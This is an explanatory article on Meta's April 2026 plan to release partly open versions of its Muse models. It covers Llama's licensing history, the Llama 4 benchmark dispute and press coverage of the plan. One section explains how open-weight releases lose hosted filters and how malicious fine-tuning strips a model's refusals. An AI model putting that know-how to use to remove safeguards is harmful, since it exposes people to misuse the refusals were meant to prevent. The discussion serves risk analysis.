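# Meta's April 2026 plan to release partly open versions of the AI models built under Alexandr Wang

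## Open weights, open source and Meta's Llama releases

Meta began publishing large language models under the name Llama in 2023, and soon let most developers download and build on them for free. On April 6, 2026, the news site Axios reported that Meta planned to be more guarded with its next models. It would eventually release open versions of the first models built under Alexandr Wang, its Chief AI Officer, but would check for new safety risks first and keep some pieces and some of its largest models proprietary. Meta later released two open-weight models, Muse Glimmer in August and Muse Spark Open in October, but kept a third, Muse Wonder, closed.

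The term "open" is imprecise because a developer can release some parts of a model and keep the rest.

### The parts of a model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights (also called parameters), billions of numbers that training gradually adjusts. Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. In post-training, the developer turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests.

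*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) sorts the parts of a model into datasets, code and weights. It distinguishes the model from the system around it, meaning the interface, standing instructions, content filters and usage logs.

| Part | What it is | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training produced, before or after post-training | Run the model on their own machines, keep private data there, and change the model by training it further |
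| Inference code | The program that loads the weights and produces output | Get the weights to work, and check the developer's test scores |
| Training code | The programs and settings behind the training run | See how the developer trained the model, and repeat the method on other data |
| Training data | The text, images and other material the model learned from | Look for bias, private information or leaked test questions; with the code and enough computing power, attempt a rebuild |
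| Post-training recipe | The example answers, the human preference rankings and the method for using them | Reproduce or alter the assistant's manner, including what it refuses |
| System-level safeguards | Filters, monitoring and account controls around a hosted model | Reuse and test them, if the developer publishes them at all |

The weights are the expensive part of a model. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, and anyone who downloads the weights avoids paying that cost. Training code and data are most useful to people who want to inspect a model or study how it was made, since few of them could afford to repeat the training run.

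### Proprietary, open-weight, open-source

A proprietary (or closed) model is one whose weights the developer does not release. Outsiders use it through a product such as a chatbot, or through an API, an interface that lets their own software send requests to the developer's servers. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model through the API, or train it a little further on their own examples. This changes how the model behaves for the customer, who still does not receive the weights.

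An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the license says and whether or not the training data and code are also released. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) uses a stricter definition, reserving the term for models that come with complete weights, the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens, a full account of the architecture, and enough code to read out the probability of every possible next token. Users of a chat window see only the finished answer, not these probabilities or any filtering applied along the way.

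"Open source" is the stricter term, and its meaning is contested. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also publishes an Open Source AI Definition. Under version 1.0, people must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To make modification possible, the developer must also provide the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information," a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The same requirements apply to "open source weights," so releasing only a weights file does not meet the definition, however permissive the license.

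The rule on data is a compromise that allows a developer to describe data it cannot share, provided the description covers where the data came from and how the developer selected and filtered it. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) calls that rule contested and reserves the label "fully open source" for projects that publish the data itself, such as the OLMo models from the research institute Ai2. Most models that companies advertise as open source meet neither standard.

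### Why a release is final

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot change or delete their copies. Hosting sites can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a motivated person will find another copy. A company can fix a model it hosts for every user at once, but a corrected open-weight version reaches only the people who install it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. That is a good reason for a company to start closed if it is unsure how dangerous its model is.

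The developer also loses most of its safeguards when it releases the weights. When someone asks a hosted chatbot for help making a pathogen, a filter may block the request before it reaches the model, or the model may refuse because of its post-training. A second filter may block the answer, and the company may notice the attempt and close the account. Someone who has downloaded the weights faces only the refusal, because the filters and account controls run on the company's servers. Developers who build on an open-weight model have to supply their own, as OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns users of its two open-weight models.

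Tse and colleagues report that an attacker can undo a model's refusals by training it on a small number of harmful examples, which the model itself will write on request. This is called malicious fine-tuning. Ordinary users don't need the skill to do it, because one competent team can remove the refusals and post the altered model for everyone. *Beyond the binary*, a report by the European think tank CFG, cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it, and standard tests often missed the change.

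Before release, developers can test how dangerous a model could become by attacking it themselves. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b for biological and hacking tasks and concluded that even then it stayed below the company's threshold for "High" capability. Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has no such knowledge for later fine-tuning to recover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a finding that filtering resists malicious fine-tuning ten times better than defenses added after training. Filtering does not help when a user supplies the missing information through a search tool. Closed models are not fully protected either, because customers can sometimes weaken their refusals through a fine-tuning API.

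### Total and active parameters

Anyone may download an open-weight model, but not everyone can run it, and its advertised size is a poor guide to who can. In a dense model, essentially the whole network processes every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain parallel blocks called "experts", and a small router picks only a few of them for each token.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, has 116.8 billion parameters, of which 114.71 billion are in its expert blocks. Each block holds 128 experts, and a router picks 4 of them for each token, so a token uses 114.71 × 4/128, or about 3.58 billion, of those parameters. Another 0.96 billion relate tokens to one another (attention), and 0.58 billion turn the result into a prediction. The model therefore has about 5.1 billion active parameters, less than a twentieth of the total.

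Active parameters largely determine how much computation each token requires. Total parameters determine how much memory the machine needs, since the next token may use any expert. OpenAI compressed the expert weights to a little over four bits each, and the whole model fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics chip. The largest Llama 3.1 model is dense, meaning that all of its 405 billion parameters are active. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, more than ten such chips can hold.

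### Llama 1 to 3

Meta announced the first Llama on February 24, 2023, in *Introducing LLaMA*. The model came in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, under a license for noncommercial research. Academics, government bodies and industrial laboratories could apply for access, which Meta would grant case by case to "prevent misuse".

That arrangement lasted a few days before the full model appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. In June Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that the company should have foreseen the leak and appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk. As an example, they said that ChatGPT refuses to write a note from someone posing as a person's son and begging for money, while Llama writes it. The senators granted that open release helps research and competition, but they complained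 that Meta had put the model beyond its own control with few protections in it. They asked whether the company had considered offering researchers an API instead.

Meta released Llama 2 for research and commercial use on July 18, 2023. Meta's Llama 2 license (2023) barred developers from using the model or its output to improve any other large language model. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly active users had to request a separate license, which Meta could refuse at its discretion. Fortune (2023) interpreted this requirement as a move to lock out rivals and discussed TikTok's owner, ByteDance, in that context.

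The clause's limit of 700 million users applies only to the calendar month before each version's release, so a start-up that passes it afterwards keeps its rights to the version it already has. The clause doesn't affect nearly all developers, but it effectively gives Meta a veto over use of the models by its few direct competitors.

Llama 3 followed in April 2024 with models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 added the 405-billion-parameter flagship in July. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports quality comparable on many tasks to GPT-4, then among OpenAI's leading models. The release covered only some rows of the table above. Meta published the weights from before and after post-training, described its post-training method, and added Llama Guard 3, an optional separate model that screens inputs and outputs. It disclosed the makeup of the 15.6 trillion tokens of training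 text (50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code, 8% multilingual) and its filtering methods, but did not list the sources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that Llama releases include inference code but no training code.

Meta loosened the license slightly with Llama 3.1. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024) shows that Meta dropped the ban on using Llama to improve other language models. Instead, developers who train a model on Llama's output and distribute it must begin the new model's name with "Llama". The 700-million clause stayed in 3.1 and in Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), which also requires developers to display "Built with Llama" and obey an acceptable use policy. Under the 3.2 agreement, Meta may end the rights of anyone in breach, who must then delete the model. This is the closest thing to a recall that an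 open-weight developer has, but it depends on users complying with the license.

Llama was open-weight, but Meta called it open source. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* objected that Llama 2's license discriminated against some groups of users and fields of use, which an open-source license may not do. The organization accepted that Meta might want to hold off competitors, but objected to the label. Its later statement, *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, accused the company of "open washing" and complained that newer terms excluded people in the European Union. The objection holds under the older software definition, even without considering the missing data and training code. The criticism did little to slow adoption. In the late summer of 2024, Meta counted more than 20 million Llama downloads in one month on Hugging Face, the main site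 for sharing models. Llama 4 was also open-weight when it came out in 2025, and the Muse models have their own license.

### Zuckerberg's case for openness

Zuckerberg set out his reasons for releasing Llama openly in "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", an essay he published on July 23, 2024, the day Llama 3.1 came out. He expected open AI models to overtake closed ones, as the free operating system Linux had overtaken the closed versions of Unix sold by big companies. Developers, he wrote, want to train and adapt their own models, keep sensitive data away from outside vendors, and avoid depending on a supplier who can change the model or the price. They also want to save money, and he estimated that running the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 cost about half as much as running a closed model such as GPT-4o.

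The comparison with Linux makes Llama sound more open than it is. Programmers can read Linux's source code to learn why it behaves as it does, and can rebuild it from scratch. Llama users get the finished model and can alter it, but they lack the data and training code that would explain it. They can still get the practical benefits Zuckerberg listed (adaptation, privacy and independence), because these require only the weights.

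Zuckerberg argued that open models should be safer because more people can examine them, and that institutions with large computing resources can use them to hold off bad actors who have little computing power. He proposed judging a model by whether it helps someone do harm beyond what they could quickly find through a search engine. Risk researchers call this marginal risk, and it is a sensible test for a single release. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a series of releases, each adding an acceptable amount of risk, can together add a large amount. On China, he thought closing American models would mostly disadvantage the United States and its allies, because a determined state could steal the weights anyway.

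He openly said that releasing Llama served Meta's own interests. Apple's control over what Meta could build on the iPhone had taught him not to depend on a competitor's platform, and an open standard would protect Meta from the same problem in AI. He argued that Meta would give up little advantage by giving away any one model, because rivals were moving so fast that no lead lasted. Unlike the closed developers, Meta also didn't rely on selling access to models, so a free Llama undercut their revenue but not Meta's. That last argument holds only as long as Meta doesn't have a business selling model access.

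## From Llama 4 to the Avocado and Mango projects, April 2025 to March 2026

Giving models away helps Meta only if developers want them, and Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed developers. Zuckerberg then put new people in charge of Meta's AI work. By December, people inside the company were telling reporters that its next language model, code-named Avocado, might be closed.

### Llama 4

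On April 5, 2025, Meta released the weights of two models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a much larger one, Behemoth. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) presents them as the first Llama models to use a mixture of experts. They could take in images and video frames as well as text.

| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Experts | Status in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 17 billion | 109 billion | 16 | Open-weight |
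| Maverick | 17 billion | 400 billion | 128 | Open-weight |
| Behemoth | 288 billion | Nearly 2 trillion | 16 | Still in training |

At four bits per parameter, Scout takes up about 55 gigabytes and fits on one 80-gigabyte chip. Maverick needs a server with several of them. Neither suits an ordinary laptop, which can run the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Later that month, in an interview titled *Mark Zuckerberg*, Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that this small model had been the most popular of its generation and that a Llama 4 model of similar size was still to come.

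Meta used a technique called distillation, training the smaller models to reproduce the output of the larger Behemoth. Zuckerberg estimated that a distilled model could keep 90 or 95% of the large model's intelligence at a tenth of the size. He later scrapped Behemoth without releasing it to the public.

Meta reported that Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a broad range of tests, and matched a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on reasoning and coding. Meta could have chosen harder rivals, because several developers already had reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Meta had none. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that even Behemoth trailed OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek's R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on several tests. Zuckerberg told Patel that a reasoning model would come "at some point", and that consumers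 would rather have a good answer in half a second than wait half a minute for a better one.

### The benchmark dispute

Meta also announced that Maverick had scored 1417 on Chatbot Arena, a website run by the company LMArena. Visitors to the site type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into chess-style ratings, under which a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests. Maverick's score put it in second place, but Meta had used an "experimental chat version" that was different from the model developers could download.

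*Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, from the German news site Heise, concedes that LMArena's rules did not forbid customized models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the name of its entry. But Meta had not explained that the downloadable model might score differently. LMArena complained in a statement, reposted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), that Meta should have made the customization clearer. It changed its policies and added the downloadable model to the leaderboard.

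The released version ranked about 32nd, below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to TechEDT's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Some of the gap came from the length and formatting of answers. When LMArena corrected for these, the experimental version dropped from second place to fifth, according to the technology news site The Decoder. It still ranked far above the released version, which suggests that Meta had tuned more than length and formatting.

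Zuckerberg acknowledged to Patel that his team had found it "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that could top the Arena, and that the released model had no such tuning. He argued that leaderboards are a poor guide to what people want from a product. That is a reasonable criticism of the Arena, but it doesn't excuse advertising the tuned model's score.

Meta had also privately tested many versions. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 unreleased Meta models on the Arena in a single month before Llama 4 came out. A developer who tests many versions and publishes only the best score benefits from luck as well as quality. If 27 equally good models had randomly varying scores, the highest would typically be about two standard deviations above their true level. The count does not prove that Meta picked its 1417 model this way. Several of the researchers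 disclose that they work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena thanked them for the feedback and said it planned to improve the site.

A more serious accusation concerned benchmarks with fixed questions. If a developer trains a model on the test questions, the model can memorize the answers and score well without becoming more capable. According to Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark*, someone claiming to be a former Meta employee alleged on 1Point3Acres, a forum popular with Chinese speakers in North America, that Meta had done this. In the post, quoted in Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*, the person wrote that the model had fallen far behind the best open models and that company leaders had suggested mixing test questions into post-training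 to make the results look acceptable.

Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice president for generative AI, denied it. "That's simply not true and we would never do that," he wrote, as quoted in ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores*. He blamed the uneven quality users were seeing on the software hosting companies used to run the models, which he expected to take several days to stabilize.

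The dispute revived in January 2026, when Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that, in the interview, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. His account fits what happened on the Arena and suggests that Meta did the same elsewhere. It does not support the claim about test questions, for which the public evidence is still an anonymous post. LeCun also said he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, so he may have been repeating what colleagues told him.

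### Why Llama 4 fell behind

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, explained the failure to Kantrowitz (2026) in *Meta's Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*. A laboratory normally has some people improving the current model while others explore new approaches for later ones. He said Meta had put everything into Llama 3, including the ideas that should have gone into its successors. When work on Llama 4 began, the company was behind on reasoning and on mixture-of-experts models.

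LeCun gave a similar account from the research side. He said his colleagues had plenty of new ideas, but the product teams chose safe, proven methods. Both men had reasons to slant their accounts, since LeCun was leaving on bad terms and Bosworth was promoting the team that had replaced the old one. But they agreed that new research had stopped reaching the models, and neither blamed the decision to publish the weights.

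### The Scale AI deal and Meta Superintelligence Labs

According to LeCun, Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI organization. CNBC's *From Llamas to Avocados* (2025), citing unnamed people with knowledge of the matter, reports that Chris Cox, the chief product officer, lost responsibility for that division after the release.

Zuckerberg looked outside the company for replacements. In June 2025, Meta spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in Scale AI, whose main business was labeling the data used to train AI models. The price valued Scale at about $29 billion. The shares carried no votes, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models*, so Meta did not gain formal control of the company. The deal also brought Meta Alexandr Wang, Scale's 28-year-old founder and chief executive,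 and a handful of his top engineers and researchers. CNBC described the payment as money spent to hire them.

On June 30, Zuckerberg gathered Meta's AI teams into a new organization, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), and made Wang the company's first chief AI officer, as Fortune (2025) reported. Nat Friedman, who had run the software-hosting company GitHub, took charge of products and applied research. Shengjia Zhao, who helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, also joined. In August, Wang became head of TBD Lab, a small unit within MSL assigned to build the next frontier model. Its members worked near Zuckerberg's office and did not use the internal network where Meta employees had long discussed their work, according to CNBC's sources.

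Some recruits received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars over several years, Bloomberg reporters Wagner and Griffin wrote in *Inside Meta's gamble on monetizable AI tech* (2025).

The reorganization put LeCun, who had been at Meta for more than a decade, under Wang. In October, Meta cut 600 jobs from MSL, including some in the research group FAIR. *The rise of Yann LeCun, the 65-year-old NYU professor* (Smith, 2025) cites a November Financial Times report that LeCun had told colleagues he would leave to start a company. CNBC's sources said the cuts played a key role in his decision, and LeCun declined to comment.

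In his January interview, LeCun called Wang "inexperienced" in research and said that nobody tells a researcher like him what to do. He also disagreed with the new team about large language models, which he considers a dead end on the way to superintelligence. His start-up trains models on video and spatial data so that they learn how the physical world works. The Decoder's account of the interview mentions no quarrel about open weights. His departure shows how far control had passed to Wang's team, but it is weak evidence about why Meta's policy on openness changed.

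### Zuckerberg's July 2025 statement

In July 2025, CNBC reported that leaders of the new lab had questioned Meta's open-source strategy and preferred to build a more powerful proprietary model. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company's position on open source was "unchanged".

At the end of that month, Zuckerberg published a memo on his plans for superintelligence. He wrote that Meta would need to be rigorous about reducing the risks and "careful about what we choose to open source". This made each release a separate decision, without ruling any out. Only three months earlier, he had told Patel that Meta builds the models it wants and then open-sources them so that others can use them.

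He gave safety as the reason. This did not necessarily contradict his 2024 argument that open models are safer, since a developer can believe that and still think some future models are too dangerous to release. But the people who described Meta's plans to reporters that winter talked mostly about Llama 4's failure and money.

### The December reports

On December 9, 2025, CNBC reported that Meta was developing a model called Avocado. CNBC's sources, who lacked permission to speak publicly, said it was a frontier model meant to succeed Llama and "could be" proprietary. They said many people at Meta had expected it before the end of the year, but the company was now aiming for the first quarter of 2026. A Meta spokesperson disputed the delay, saying that training was going to plan with "no meaningful timing changes". The spokesperson did not say in the statement whether the model would be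 open.

Wagner and Griffin's story appeared the next day and also relied on unnamed people familiar with the plans. They reported that Meta might launch Avocado as a closed model and sell access to it, and they expected the launch in the spring. Their sources described Wang as an advocate of closed models.

Both stories treated a closed release as a possibility. Other outlets made it sound settled, as in The Decoder's *Meta is reportedly ditching open Llama models for Avocado*, which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting. The two stories do show that people in different conversations with reporters thought a closed release likely enough to mention. Those people could not know what Meta would do with later models, or whether it might open this one after a delay.

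Later in December, Meghan Bobrowsky of The Wall Street Journal revealed in *Meta is developing a new image and video-focused AI model* that Meta was building a second project, Mango, alongside Avocado. Her information came from an internal question-and-answer session with Wang and Cox, so her story was better sourced than the others because it traced the plans to named executives. According to The Decoder, Wang told staff that Avocado should be especially good at programming, and Meta planned to release both models in the first half of 2026. The Journal's account, as other outlets relayed it, did not settle whether either model would be open. Meta's new image and video models came out in July 2026.

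Selling access would remove one of Zuckerberg's main reasons for openness, which was that Meta had no such business to protect. Selling access had also become more attractive because Meta was spending so much. In October 2026, Zuckerberg recalled on the podcast Cheeky Pint (*Muse Wonder*, 2026) that at the end of 2025 he had committed something like $100 billion or $200 billion before seeing the new lab's models. In January 2026, Meta announced capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion for the year. Meta recovers some of its spending through better advertising, but investors were already asking how the rest would pay off.

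### The delay

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Bosworth told reporters that MSL had delivered its first major models internally that month and that they were "very good", according to the Reuters story *Meta's new AI team delivered first key models internally this month*. On February 4, the technology publication The Information reported that Avocado had outperformed Meta's previous models, according to PYMNTS's *Meta's Avocado Delay Puts $135 Billion AI Bet Under Scrutiny*.

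Zuckerberg was more guarded, telling investors in January that the first models would be good but would "more importantly" show how fast Meta was improving. He did not say Meta would take the lead, which suggests he did not expect it to.

On March 12, the New York Times reported that Meta had postponed Avocado from March to at least May. The report relied on three unnamed people, two of whom said the model did better than Gemini 2.5, which Google had released a year earlier, but worse than Gemini 3.0 from November. Slashdot's *Meta Delays Rollout of New AI Model After Performance Concerns* includes an extract. According to The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado*, the model was weak in logical reasoning, programming and writing. The weakness in programming was awkward because Wang had singled out that skill in December.

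Rajan, Nair and Paul of Reuters then reported that their own source, a person familiar with the matter, also placed Avocado between the two Gemini models and expected its release in May or June. Meta's spokesperson did not deny the delay or the comparison, and repeated Zuckerberg's remark about the rapid trajectory. The ranking is fairly well supported, although Reuters' source could have been one of the people who spoke to the Times. It is also compatible with the favorable reports from January and February, because a model can easily beat Llama 4 and still trail Google's models. Meta released Avocado earlier than the source predicted, on April 8, under the name Muse Spark.

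The Times' sources also said leaders of Meta's AI division had discussed temporarily licensing Gemini to run Meta's AI products, but had not reached a decision. Licensing Gemini would have left Meta dependent on a competitor, which Zuckerberg had said he wanted to avoid after his experience with Apple. Bosworth later told Kantrowitz that Meta did rent models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and that having its own competitive model limited how much those companies could charge. His remarks make the discussions about Gemini plausible but do not confirm them.

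### Did Chinese use of Llama turn Meta away from openness?

CNBC's sources also said that some people at Meta were upset that DeepSeek had used parts of Llama's architecture in R1, the reasoning model it released in early 2025. The sources said this strengthened the case for abandoning the open strategy.

A network's architecture is the plan of what its layers do and how they connect. R1 may well share components with Llama, since language models have many in common, but its architecture is different. R1 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, whereas every Llama before the fourth generation was dense, so R1 cannot be a retrained copy of one of those models. Beebom's *Meta Releases Llama 4 AI Models* points out that Llama 4 adopted the mixture-of-experts design, which DeepSeek was already using.

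Meta had described Llama's architecture in its technical papers, so a competitor could copy it without downloading the weights. To prevent that, Meta would have had to stop publishing its methods as well as keep the weights private.

The timing is also wrong for R1 to have been the main cause. Meta released Llama 4 openly after R1 came out, and Zuckerberg was still defending openness that April. He told Patel that it was good overall to have many strong open models besides Llama, and he worried that other companies might stop releasing theirs if Meta stopped. He was concerned that Chinese models might carry their makers' values, or write code with hidden weaknesses that a foreign intelligence service could exploit, which are arguments for offering an American open model.

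CNBC's sources called Llama 4 a significant catalyst for the change, and Bloomberg's sources said support for openness faded after the model performed poorly. Resentment of DeepSeek may have helped the people who already wanted a closed model, but there is little evidence that it had a larger effect.

Chinese competition probably mattered more than Chinese borrowing. When Llama 3 came out, Meta could offer developers something they had trouble finding elsewhere. By the time of Llama 4, developers could download strong models from DeepSeek and others, and Meta got less attention for giving away its own. Wagner and Griffin's sources said that Wang's team was also distilling from several outside models to train Avocado, including Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

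## What Axios reported on April 6, 2026

After the December stories, speculation grew that Meta would stop open releases altogether. Axios' *Scoop: Meta to open source versions of its next AI models*, published on April 6, described a compromise in which Meta would release some of its new models openly and keep others closed. The story is short, quotes nobody, and credits most of its claims to unnamed sources. Axios did not say whether these sources worked at Meta, but they described Wang's opinions and Meta's private expectations for its models, so they were probably insiders or people insiders had briefed.

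### The claims

Axios's central claim was that Meta planned to "eventually" offer versions of the new models under an open-source license. Axios wrote that it "has learned" this, without mentioning a source. "Eventually" sets no date, whereas Meta had released the Llama 4 weights on the day it announced the models. "Versions" could mean the same weights that ran Meta's own products or a much smaller model trained to imitate them.

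Axios used the words "open source license" but gave no terms, so the phrase alone doesn't establish that Meta meant to drop the restrictions it had placed on Llama. The press routinely called Llama open source too, despite the Open Source Initiative's objections.

According to the sources, before any open release Meta wanted to keep "some pieces" proprietary and make sure the open versions did not add "new levels of safety risk". Whether a model adds new risk depends on the baseline. A much more capable model could fail when compared with Meta's earlier releases, simply because it was more capable, but might pass when compared with everything people can already download from other developers. The second comparison would get easier to pass each time a competitor released a stronger model, and it is closer to the marginal-risk test that Zuckerberg proposed in 2024. Axios did not report which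 comparison Meta had in mind, who would do the testing, or whether Meta would publish the results.

The sources also said Wang had indicated that Meta would keep "some of its largest new models" proprietary, so it could still open other large models. They gave no reason for keeping these closed.

They said Meta knew its models might not be competitive "across the board" with the ones OpenAI and Anthropic were about to release, but believed its models would still have strengths that appealed to consumers. This fits the March reports that Avocado trailed Google's best model. The claim is more believable because people close to a company rarely volunteer that its product is behind, but lowering expectations two days before a launch can also help the launch.

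In a separate paragraph labeled "Our thought bubble", Axios commented that Meta's approach increasingly looked like a hedge, open enough to win over developers but closed where Meta thought its biggest models gave it an edge. The competitive motive is Axios' guess. It appears only in this comment, and none of the sources is on record as saying it. The guess is plausible because Bloomberg had reported that Meta might sell access to Avocado, and it is hard to charge much for a model that anyone can run without paying Meta.

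### How the story changed in retelling

Other outlets soon rewrote the story, and several made it more definite. The Decoder's *Meta plans to open-source parts of its new AI models* reported that Meta would not make the largest models publicly available, dropping the word "some". It also said the new models "won't" match the competition in every area, where Axios had written "may not". eWeek's *Meta Prepares to Launch New AI Models Under Alexandr Wang* (2026) described the pieces Meta would keep as the most powerful "frontier" components, though Axios had not described them at all.

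The most common change was to merge Meta's two conditions into one. Axios listed keeping pieces proprietary and checking for risk as separate aims. Business Today's *Meta to open source next-gen AI models* (2026) said Meta might keep parts private so that the models don't create new safety risks. Gizmodo's *As Meta Flounders, It Reportedly Plans to Open Source Its New AI Models* mentioned proprietary parts "for alleged safety purposes", and heise online's *Meta: New AI models to be partly open-source* said Meta would hold back components "for security reasons". The heise article was translated from German, which uses one word for both safety and security. That may explain the choice of word, but not the added motive. MediaPost wrote that Meta would release closed models first for two reasons, to manage safety risks and to "protect specifications".

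If Meta withheld a component because it was dangerous, the company might release it after finding a way to make it safe. Good test results would not change a decision to withhold a component to protect a product.

heise online also wrote that Meta wanted to release much of the new models' source code, and concluded that some of them might be more open than Llama, which came without training code or data. Axios had not mentioned source code. Readers of heise could therefore expect more openness than before, while readers of The Decoder would expect much less, and both outlets were summarizing the same few sentences.

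SentiSense's machine-written summary, *Meta to Open Source Next AI Models, Shift Focus to AI*, went furthest, stating as fact that the open versions would have fewer parameters and skip some post-training. SiliconANGLE's *Meta developing open-source versions of upcoming AI models* (2026) had clearly presented both details as possibilities.

### What the "pieces" might have been

A developer can withhold many different things, with very different effects on the people who download the model.

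| Possible piece | What developers would lose | Did Meta release it with Llama? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the larger models | The strongest models in the family | Usually, though it scrapped Behemoth |
| Weights from after post-training | A ready-made assistant, including its refusals | Yes |
| Post-training recipe | The means to reproduce that assistant | In part; it described the method for Llama 3 |
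| Training code | The means to repeat the training run | No |
| Training data | The chance to inspect what the model learned from | No |
| Tools and safeguards around the model | Features and filters in Meta's own products | In part; it published the filter model Llama Guard 3 |

Axios's wording leaves unclear whether "some pieces" meant the training code and data or the weights of the larger models. If it meant the code and data, Meta's plan was no more closed than its practice with Llama. If it meant the weights, "some pieces" and "some of its largest new models" described the same decision.

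The first of SiliconANGLE's three guesses was that the open versions might lack some of the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. These experts are parts of a single network, which makes them harder to detach than SiliconANGLE suggested when it described them as separate networks, each suited to different tasks. Removing some would probably make the model somewhat worse at many things, and it would not reliably eliminate a specific dangerous skill.

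Its second guess, that the open versions might have fewer parameters, was the most likely because other companies were already releasing small open models alongside large closed ones. The third was that Meta might skip some post-training. That could protect Meta's methods for building an assistant, but it would be an odd safety measure because the open versions would lack trained refusals.

SiliconANGLE also reasoned that if Meta was leaving out features for safety, Avocado must be good at writing code related to cybersecurity. This inference depends on merging Meta's two conditions, so the Axios story doesn't support it.

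### Alibaba and Google that spring

Axios compared Meta with Alibaba, which had just withheld the weights of its best new Qwen models, "reversing" its earlier openness. On April 2, Alibaba had released Qwen3.6-Plus, a model for programming and other multistep work, through its own apps and cloud service. The Decoder's *Alibaba launches Qwen3.6-Plus, its third proprietary AI model in days* attributes the change to Alibaba's wish to earn more from business customers while its cloud division faced strong competition from ByteDance. Prices started at 2 yuan (about 29 cents) per million input tokens, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.6-Plus, targeting agentic coding* (2026).

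"Reversing" exaggerates the change, because Alibaba already kept some of its best models closed. *Alibaba expands Qwen3 family with 1 trillion parameter Max*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Qwen3-Max had closed weights, like Alibaba's other Max models. The article lists Qwen3-Omni, which handles audio as well as text and images, as open-weight. Its successor, Qwen3.5-Omni, came out on March 31, 2026 without downloadable weights. So Alibaba was extending an existing policy to a kind of model it had previously released with open weights.

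Alibaba also kept releasing weights. In *Alibaba Unveils Qwen3.6-Plus to Accelerate Agentic AI Deployment for Enterprises* (2026), Alibaba Cloud promised open versions of selected Qwen3.6 models in "developer-friendly sizes". Alibaba later released two, with 27 billion and 35 billion parameters, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. The more capable Qwen3.6-Plus, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and Qwen3.7-Max stayed closed.

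Google had divided its models this way from the start, keeping Gemini closed and offering a smaller family called Gemma for download. It released Gemma 4 on the same day as Qwen3.6-Plus. The Next Web's *Google launches Gemma 4* (2026) describes four sizes based on the same research as Gemini 3. The smallest can run on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer. The largest has 31 billion parameters, which take up about 62 gigabytes at two bytes each, so it fits on one 80-gigabyte chip. It is less than a thirteenth the size of the biggest Llama 3.1 model.

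The license was the larger change. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced the first Gemma models under Apache 2.0, a standard software license approved by the Open Source Initiative. It lets anyone use, change and sell the software, provided they keep the legal notices and mark the files they change. Unlike Llama's license, it has no acceptable use policy and no limit on a company's number of users. Google told developers that they would no longer have to "navigate prescriptive terms of service". However, the license alone does not make Gemma 4 an open-source model in the strict sense.

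Meta had offered its best available model, Llama, on restrictive terms, while Google now offered a much smaller model on permissive ones. Meta's plan to release "versions" under "an open source license" could have followed either approach, or combined a small model with a restrictive license, which would have been worse for developers than both.

### First reactions

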